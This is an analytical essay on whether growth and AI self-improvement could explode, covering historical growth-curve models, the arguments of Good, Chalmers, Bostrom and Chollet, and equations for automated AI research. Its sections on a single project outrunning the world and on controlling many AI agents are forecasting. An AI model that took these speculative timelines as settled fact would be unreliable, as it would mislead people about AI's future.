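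The slowdown came from people having fewer children. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), puts the world average at 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. People were getting richer during the slowdown, so the cause wasn't hunger or crowding, as it would have been for the fruit flies. One common explanation is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

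### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group fitted the data well but only sketched a mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied a proper one in two steps. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who thought that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Kremer writes output as Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is the population and α is less than 1 because land is fixed. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1). If births and deaths hold it at subsistence, every improvement in A raises the population. With α at two-thirds, for example, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

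The other step concerns ideas. An invention costs the same to develop whether ten people use it or ten million, and Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of making one, however large the population. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and technology grows at a rate gp, where g is research productivity per person and p is population. Together, the two steps imply that population grows at a rate of gp/(1 − α), which is proportional to population. This is the 1960 formula with its power set to exactly 1.

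Readers can test this against Kremer's own table. Between 1800 and 1960, the population rose 3.4-fold and its growth rate 3.5-fold, a very close match. The match is looser further back. From 4000 to 1000 BC, the population rose about sevenfold but its growth rate only doubled.

He also found something close to a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the places that started with more people should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five cases aren't many, and the places differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals could be domesticated. The ranking is still better evidence than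 a curve, because it could easily have come out differently.

Kremer extended the model to cover the falling birth rate. Population can't adjust instantly, so when ideas come fast enough, incomes rise above subsistence. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth then slows. The explosive growth in his simple model therefore leads to its own end, at least for as long as only people have ideas.

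### One curve or several jumps

Since 1960 the more ambitious models have used world output instead of population. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, thinks the economy grew at a steady rate for a very long time, jumped to a much faster steady rate, and later jumped again. He doubts that growth ever followed a single accelerating curve.

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | When it became the largest part of growth |
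|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Output grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson calculated that another jump of similar size would make output double every one to two weeks, which he revised to days seven months later. Most of his estimates put the next transition within this century or early in the next. His model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better.

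A strength of this view is that steady growth since 1950 doesn't count against another jump, since growth is steady between jumps. Its weakness is that it extrapolates from two jumps, or three if we accept Hanson's counting of the earlier growth of animal brains as a mode. The estimate for the industrial mode also hasn't matched later growth. Doubling every 6.3 years means growing by 11% a year. In 2000 Hanson wrote that the economy was still in the middle of a slow transition towards that rate, but growth has since stayed at about 3%.

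Roodman, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to fitting a single curve, using statistics more carefully than earlier researchers had. In his model, the growth rate of world output Y is roughly sY^B plus a constant for decay plus random shocks. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and the curve without the shocks has a vertical asymptote. The shocks represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects persist, so an early disaster can delay later growth by centuries. Roodman fitted the model to output since 10,000 BC and got a B of 0.55, so doubling the economy raises the main part of its growth rate by nearly half.

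He then ran the model forward from 2019. In half of the simulations, output reaches infinity by 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and the chance in the model that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data move the median to 2041 or 2060. Using population alone moves it to 2175, because those figures include the collapse in births.

The tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman's own checks suggest that it isn't. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only and measured how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. Random errors would not cluster like this. On a smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that ends in 2047, growth in any year is 1 divided by the product of 0.55 and the years remaining. That gives almost 7% for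 2020 and almost 9% for 2026, two to three times the world economy's recent growth rate.

The results of Kremer, Hanson and Roodman are also not independent, because all three depend heavily on the same ancient population estimates. For most of history, "output" is little more than that population multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman tested the effect of making the oldest figures much higher or much lower, and the median date moved by only three or four years. But such adjustments cannot show whether growth came in jumps, as in Hanson's model, or followed Roodman's curve, because the figures for early periods are thousands of years apart.

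### After the slowdown

The data for recent decades are much better, and they show no acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on world output since the year 0, lists how long each doubling took. The first took a thousand years and the second about six hundred. By 1975 a doubling took only fifteen years. The next took twenty, and on Roodman's figures output doubled again in the nineteen years from 2000 to 2019. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits output very well with a curve even steeper than von Foerster's, but the fit stops in 1973, probably because growth stopped accelerating around then.

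Some economists think modern growth has been slower than even a steady percentage rate. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, tends to rise by the same amount each year, as in the linear column of the first section's table, so its percentage growth gradually falls. For the distant past, Philippon (2022) suggests in *Additive Growth* a series of straight lines, with the yearly step changing from time to time, which looks more like Hanson's history than Roodman's.

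The version of the trend argument that gives a date fails. The curves that point to 2026 or 2047 assume that the growth rate keeps rising, and for about fifty years it hasn't. This slowdown doesn't prove that growth will never speed up again. Roodman observes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of invention. He also points out that economists find steady growth surprisingly hard to explain. Their standard models produce it only by assuming that something important, such as technology or the workforce, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output feeds back into everything that produces it, output in the models usually explodes or collapses.

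This is why the falling birth rate matters so much. For most of history, people had ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported more people, who had more ideas. The link from output to population broke when richer parents began to have smaller families. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that growth models without that link are consistent with the lack of acceleration since 1880, but that growth in the same models can accelerate without limit if more output again leads to more people.

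In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that AI could restore the loop. A rich society can't easily turn its money into more human researchers, but it could buy computers and run AI researchers on them. Their discoveries would raise output, which would pay for more computers. Roodman likewise considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. The new loop would also run faster than the old one, because copying a program is much quicker than raising a scientist. For the same reason, a curve fitted to the age of human inventors can't show when the new loop would start.

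The argument holds only if AI replaces researchers rather than just helping them. If people still have to do some essential part of the work, their number still limits the number of ideas, however many machines assist them. The extra researchers must also more than offset the growing difficulty of finding anything new. Population figures from 10,000 BC can't settle whether either condition will be met.

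## The argument that intelligence can improve itself explosively

Good thought he could show that machines would take over the work of invention without looking at any historical data. The core of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is three sentences long and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
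2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Anyone who accepts the definition has little reason to doubt that such a machine would be a good designer. The problem is the step Good calls unquestionable. A machine that can build a better one may never do so. If it does, that improvement or the next may be tiny, or each may take fifty years.

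Good also compares the machine with any one human, but the people who build AI work in organisations of thousands, with many computers. A machine could be cleverer than each of its designers and still be worse at design than all of them together. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *From AGI to ASI* by reserving the word superintelligence for a system more capable than a large organisation of people.

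### Chalmers's stricter version

Chalmers splits the argument into three premises, so that a critic has to say which one is wrong:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from building what they could build, such as a war, a shortage, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so he is much more cautious than Good, who expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

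How easily people can go beyond human-level AI depends on the method they use to reach it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way to make a human-level intelligence, isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. But engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so if machine learning produces human-level AI, it will probably produce more intelligent AI soon afterwards.

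For the last step, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than the people who built it. If the thesis holds, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. The 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human.

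It is unclear what "a hundred times as intelligent" means, and Chalmers admits that the result depends on the scale. Almost any measure of intelligence that explodes can be replaced by one that doesn't, such as its logarithm. He also shows that the argument doesn't require intelligence, only some ability that helps its owner create systems with more of that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities, such as doing science, then explode only if they rise along with programming ability, or if good programmers can build systems that have them.

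### When each gain is smaller than the last

The proportionality thesis could easily be false. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. The table shows this case and two others, with the human level set at 1.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Gains shrink slowly (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% …) | Gains halve (10%, 5%, 2.5% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
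| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 45 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 460 | 1.21 |
| Eventual ceiling | none | about 17,000 | 1.21 |

If each gain is half the one before, the process never gets more than about 21% above the human level. There is still an endless series of better machines, as Good's reasoning suggests, but there is no explosion. If each gain is only 1% smaller than the one before, the machines do pass a hundred times the human level, in 65 generations instead of 49. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly the returns diminish, and nobody can work that out from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

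The table also leaves out time. If each generation takes three years, 49 generations take 147 years, which few people would call an explosion. Chalmers expects later generations to come faster because the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky envisioned a "seed" program that might start improving itself on modest hardware. A human scientist who discovers a better way to think can't install it in his own brain or anyone else's, but a seed AI could install it in itself. If it found a better way of searching for improvements, it would use that method in its next search, without having to train a new generation of researchers. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the return on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning how much further a mind improves when it applies its improved thinking to improving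 itself. This is close to Chalmers's question about proportionality.

He later emphasized the rewriting less. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he treated self-improvement as one part of a wider question about how a system's abilities grow with more resources and further work on its design. He noted that Go programs had just improved very quickly without being anything like a seed AI.

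Bostrom put the question into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit. Suppose that an AI does all its own design work and that its intelligence has just doubled, so its optimisation power doubles too. If recalcitrance has stayed the same, intelligence now rises twice as fast, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance has also doubled, intelligence rises no faster than before. But if recalcitrance has halved, intelligence rises four times as fast, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote.

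Bostrom's model assumes the last of these cases. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes intelligence in this model as doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaching infinity at 18. Bostrom expects resistance to fall based on the history of computing. If a constant amount of effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, going from 2 to 4 takes the same effort as going from 1 to 2 but adds twice as much capability, so each unit of improvement takes half the effort.

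Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Capability in this sense also isn't the same as intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might bring a sudden leap. This is possible, but Thorstad points out that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely. The formula is still a good way to organise the question, but it doesn't give a value for the resistance.

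### Can a mind outgrow its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that the brain is only one part of what makes a person intelligent. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never learn to speak. A very gifted person born ten thousand years ago had no writing and perhaps five thousand words, and so had few chances to use the gift. If intelligence depends on bodies, tools, books and other people, then these would limit the gains from improving the brain alone.

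Chollet also says that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that we don't face every possible problem. He gives the example of predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. Someone who always puts the chance of heads at 73% does very well if that happens to be the coin's bias and badly if it isn't. Laplace's rule instead puts the chance at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This gives one half before any toss and five-sixths after four heads in a row, and within a few hundred tosses it gets close to the truth for any coin. A human can also notice that the coin is alternating between heads and tails, a pattern Laplace's rule can't capture. None of these three methods would be useful in a universe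 where the past had no bearing on the future, but in ours, each is clearly more general than the last.

Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. Human Go players learn from older players and from centuries of recorded games. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo Zero had neither. It learned only by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any human. But a computer needs very little computing time to play a game of Go, and the rules determine who won. Someone testing a new idea about AI has to run an experiment, perhaps an expensive one, and then work out what the result means. The example is a good reply to Chollet in fields where a machine can practise easily and check its own answers, which is partly true of AI research and much less true of biology.

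Chollet was right that AI would need human culture, since language models learn from human writing. But a company can now train a model on an enormous amount of that writing in a few months and copy the finished model as often as it likes, whereas every child has to start from scratch. Needing culture may therefore slow machines much less than it slows us.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) takes up the social side of the objection. It describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their reasoning contained arguments in which one point of view questioned another. When the experimenters encouraged this kind of conversation, the models got more hard problems right. Other models developed the same pattern although their training rewarded only correct answers. Evans and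 colleagues conclude that any intelligence explosion will come from billions of people and AI agents working together, not from a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence.

That objection applies to one kind of explosion, and they think another kind has already begun. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, so long as it behaves coherently from the outside. He is right about speed, since a hundred cooperating agents can improve AI as well as one can. But the number of agents could matter a great deal to anyone trying to control such a system.

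In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves and that any problem-solving process can go faster. But he says this doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because when one part of a system improves, another part holds it back. His main example is science, where the tools keep getting better, yet he thinks physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before.

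Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but he blames human bureaucracy and wouldn't expect a unified agent to have the same problem. He also points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around shortages. This disproves Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow even exponentially. But it is weak evidence for faster-than-exponential growth, since the world economy's growth rate has been steady or falling for about fifty years.

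Chollet goes too far when he says that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousand times while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might run fifty times faster. The exact number is uncertain, but it would be very strange if progress didn't speed up at all. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider the opposite case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and expect AI progress to slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

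### Fishing in a pond

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to ours, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares finding ideas to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, but the remaining ones are deeper and more cautious, so later catches take hours, then days, then weeks. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't solve this problem, because easy ideas run short no matter who is looking for them.

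Chalmers's evidence against this is thin. He argues that small differences in design ability can make large differences to what people design, citing Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

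Thorstad is right that better researchers can't replenish the supply of easy ideas, but in the proposed loop, discoveries also increase the number of researchers. A discovery that makes AI twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers to look for the next discovery. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and slows down if it doesn't. Chan and colleagues think the limited evidence favours a speed-up, at least once AI can do all of the research.

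Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in games such as chess and Go. Whether the gains look linear depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, since every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. One could fairly call this progress linear or exponential, which is the problem with scales that Chalmers had already admitted.

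His other main objection is about the burden of proof. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are as far above humans as humans are above mice. He argues that this claim is extraordinary, so its supporters must provide very good evidence for it, not just show that nothing rules it out.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, partly defends the use of formulas with an asymptote. Such a formula only has to fit for part of the growth, and the curve is so steep that ability can increase enormously in a short period. In the singular column of the first section's table, for example, the value rises from 16 to 1,000 in the last three months before the asymptote. Even if the formula failed completely once the value reached 1,000, the increase would still be more than sixtyfold.

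This makes the claim easier to believe without showing that it's true. We still need a reason to expect such a period at all. Stronger claims also need stronger evidence. Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion if years of AI progress fit into months or less, which could happen long before any machine surpassed us as far as we surpass mice. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is fair against the larger claim and against Good's "unquestionably", but less forceful against Chan and colleagues' smaller one. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained growth towards an asymptote is a strong assumption, but add that nobody yet knows at what point the obstacles will start to slow progress.

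### Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

People who expect an explosion disagree about whether one project or many groups would drive it. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008, and their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a single project might improve its AI so quickly that nobody else could catch up. Hanson expected progress to come from many groups that buy, sell and copy one another's improvements, so that the whole economy speeds up more or less together. His history of growth fits this, since no single village or factory ended up owning the faster economies that farming and industry brought.

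Yudkowsky denies that a large civilisation must always beat a single agent. One of his examples is AlphaGo Zero, which overtook everything that human players had learned about Go. Another is a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves on an internet forum with help from four chess masters. The thousands had far more combined brainpower, but people share their thoughts slowly and don't combine very well. Copies of one AI might combine much better. Still, extra players aren't much use in a chess game, which allows only one move at a time, while AI research includes a lot of work that different groups can do at once.

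Events have supported Hanson in one respect. The leading AI companies now spend a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues, so a small team with a clever program and a few computers is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world. There is also more than one project, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI does a large part of their technical work.

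But one company could still pull ahead of the others. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands these companies employ now. Suppose two companies are following the same path and one is six months behind. If AI makes the leader ten times faster, its six-month lead becomes worth five years of progress at today's pace. The second company will speed up too, but only after the leader has had six months to use its advantage. Ord therefore worries that self-improvement makes it more likely that the winner takes everything.

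The argument depends on how fast the leader accelerates and how well it can keep its discoveries secret. Followers may stay close if employees change jobs, researchers publish and customers can study the finished product, but they may fall behind if the leading company uses its best models only internally.

### How the loop runs in 2026

Leading AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. Researchers decide what to try and hand much of the work to AI agents, which write code, prepare training data and run experiments on the company's computers. The company uses the most useful results to train the next model, then puts that model to work on the one after. No leading AI system improves itself by rewriting its own program line by line, since nobody can read a large neural network that way.

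Ord counts this as recursive self-improvement, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it. It is much slower than a seed AI's self-improvement. A large training run can take three months or more, and an agent that discovers a better training method usually improves its successor rather than itself. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though it isn't clear how far this can go.

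Chalmers's premise about an extendible method now looks like his strongest. Machine learning has produced successive generations of better models through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Good partly anticipated this in 1965, when he thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

The loop has also started before AI meets Good's requirement of matching people at everything. Chalmers mentioned that a machine below the human level might begin the process if it was good enough at improving AI, though he wasn't sure that any such machine would exist. Current systems do a lot of AI research but are still worse than people at parts of it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in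 August. But GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers could finish in hours or days. People still fill such gaps, so the present loop doesn't show that AI could keep it going by itself.

These figures also don't directly test the proportionality thesis, because they count who did the work, not how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. AI could write all of a company's code while each new model improved on the last by less and less.

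Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a choice by people, or by the machines themselves, not to build the next generation. He once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might intervene to prevent one. They generally agreed that it wouldn't, because that would make another country more likely to build such machines first.

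## The mathematics of runaway growth

Whether self-improvement explodes or fizzles out depends on how quickly the gains shrink, and one equation covers most of the possible answers:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing. The left side is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The growth exponent p determines how much the speed depends on A's current level. When A doubles, it rises twice as fast if p is 1 and four times as fast if p is 2.

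The value of p determines how long each doubling of A takes compared with the last. Each doubling requires twice the increase of the one before, and A grows 2^p times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 200% as long as the last | 1,023 years | none |
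| 0.5 | 141% as long | 75 years | none |
| 1 (exponential) | the same time | 10 years | none |
| 1.01 | 99.3% as long | 9.7 years | after 145 years |
| 1.39 | 76% as long | 3.9 years | after 4.2 years |
| 2 | 50% as long | 2.0 years | after 2 years |

When p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that the asymptote moves further into the future as p falls towards 1 and disappears only when p reaches 1. This result is easy to overstate, because the curve in the row for 1.01 gets less than four months ahead of ordinary exponential growth over its first ten doublings.

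On any of these curves with an asymptote, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. When nine-tenths of the time has passed, the rate is therefore ten times what it was at the start, whatever the value of p.

### Where the exponent comes from

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces new ideas, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

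dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the amount of research labour. λ is the return to adding researchers, so doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ/A^β, which rises with extra researchers and falls with past discoveries.

With a fixed number of human researchers, p is just 1 − β, which is below 1. Progress then slows down, as in Thorstad's fishing pond, unless employers keep hiring. Full automation adds a second effect. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E gives

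p = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that their ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. (Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the same condition as two feedback loops whose strengths add up. In one, existing software makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and in the other, it does the research. If the total is above 1, AI progress speeds up without any growth in human researchers or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They don't assume the strengths stay constant, so the acceleration could stop after a while.

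### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. With a fixed human workforce, these values make p almost exactly zero, so software would improve by about the same amount every year. Full automation raises p to 1.39.

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about 16 days. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If nothing interfered, the curve would reach its asymptote two months later.

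This date can't be calculated from r alone, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both leaves r unchanged but halves that difference.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Progress is ten times faster after | Software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | 17 months | 370 times today's |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% as long | 23 months | 3,700 times |
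| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% as long | 32 months | 130,000 times |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 101% as long | never | – |

The last column may matter more than the dates. With the halved values, software has to become 130,000 times as efficient before progress is ten times faster. If physical or practical limits capped that gain at 10,000 times, progress would never exceed about six times its present pace.

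A λ of 1.40 is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because some of the extra researchers duplicate others' work. If λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, the acceleration disappears, as the bottom row shows, but changing λ alone would be unfair. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that software eventually grows at r times that rate, so historical growth is better evidence about the ratio of λ to β than about either number. Anyone who lowers λ to 1 should therefore probably lower β too, which gives the 23 months in the second row.

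AIs doing research might also duplicate less work than people do. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) argues that human scientists can communicate only through the narrow channel of language, while the parts of one large machine would have detailed access to one another. Solomonoff expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. That would be a reason to expect a λ above 1 after automation, but it wouldn't explain a λ above 1 in data about human researchers.

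The starting pace matters just as much, because every date in the example is a multiple of the first doubling time. Cunningham and colleagues mention another measure of software progress, the amount of training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Better algorithms had cut this by a factor of 700 by 2026, so training efficiency doubled about every nine months. If Chan and colleagues had started from nine months instead of 4.5, their result would have been 34 months instead of 17.

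Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, examine how uncertainty about r affects the date of the asymptote. They turn one published range for r, from about 0.7 to 2.1, into a probability distribution, with β fixed at 1.01. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the asymptote is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 put the asymptote so far away. These figures illustrate the mathematics and aren't a forecast. They also depend on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. Li and colleagues read it as the initial rate of growth, which brings the asymptote in the original example forward from 19 months to just under 17.

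They also calculate what happens if a company moves some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. If it moves half of them permanently and λ is 1.40, everything takes 2.6 times as long, so the asymptote is about 50 months away instead of 19. To remove the asymptote and make growth exponential, the company has to keep increasing the share it moves, to 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

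### Between exponential growth and an asymptote

If the speed of progress is a power of A, all faster-than-exponential growth has an asymptote. Ord points out that this is only a feature of powers. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum, but it grows so slowly that more than 12,000 doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. A therefore eventually passes every finite level but doesn't reach infinity at any date. This is the double exponential growth in the first section's table. Squaring the logarithm brings the asymptote back, because the doubling times then shrink roughly as 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 times the length of the first.

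The roboticist Hans Moravec had found this borderline long before. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) imagined computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. If their speed is proportional to total knowledge, both grow exponentially. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, both become infinite in a finite time. He was surprised to find that the change from one behavior to the other happened somewhere between these cases, where he had expected tame growth. Four years later he showed that raising knowledge to any power above 1 was enough to produce the change, but multiplying it by its logarithm was not.

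In one of his 1999 models, humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed. When computers contribute 1% as much as people do, growth is only 1% faster than without their help. If computer speed originally doubled every two years, the asymptote is about 13 years away at that point, and two years away by the time computers contribute as much as people. So a feedback loop that leads to an asymptote can look like ordinary exponential growth for most of its history.

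In a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), Hal Finney objected that knowledge couldn't keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more and more computers would waste effort. Moravec had already conceded that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so it can't always multiply computer speed. But the asymptote remained even when he considerably weakened the assumption that it does. Diminishing returns would remove the asymptote only if they were strong enough to bring the exponent down to 1, and Finney's argument doesn't show that they are.

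Kurzweil prefers the form with a logarithm. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he reasons that each user of a network gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, so a network of n users is worth about n log n. He applies the same rule to knowledge. He also finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, but that is a poor reason for choosing a double exponential, which also soon far exceeds finite resources. The double exponential in the first section's table passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about 16 years.

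Kurzweil's appendix also derives a double exponential another way. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the resources people devote to computing, and those resources grow exponentially along with the economy. In this version, the acceleration comes entirely from increased spending and would stop if spending stopped growing, so it isn't self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Kurzweil's data on computer prices aren't enough to distinguish the two versions.

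Ord thinks A log A is plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each gains a little from the others' discoveries. But he admits this case is narrow, because any duplication of work or growing difficulty of finding ideas could easily push growth back below exponential. His stronger reason to expect acceleration without an asymptote is that improvements take time.

### Why each round needs to get shorter

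Solomonoff's 1985 model was an early attempt to estimate the timing of the feedback between AI and computing. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many AI computer scientists as human ones. A fixed yearly budget would then buy more AI scientists each year. If the first year's budget could buy as many AI scientists as there were human ones, their number would reach infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but that growth of at least a hundredfold seemed very likely in the 11-year case.

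Ord simplifies Solomonoff's idea to the series from the first section, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because the designers have to wait for a factory to make the chips.

| Years elapsed | Speed if rounds can shrink without limit | Speed if no round takes less than three months |
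|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no value | 32 |
| 5 | no value | 512 |
| 10 | no value | about 540 million |

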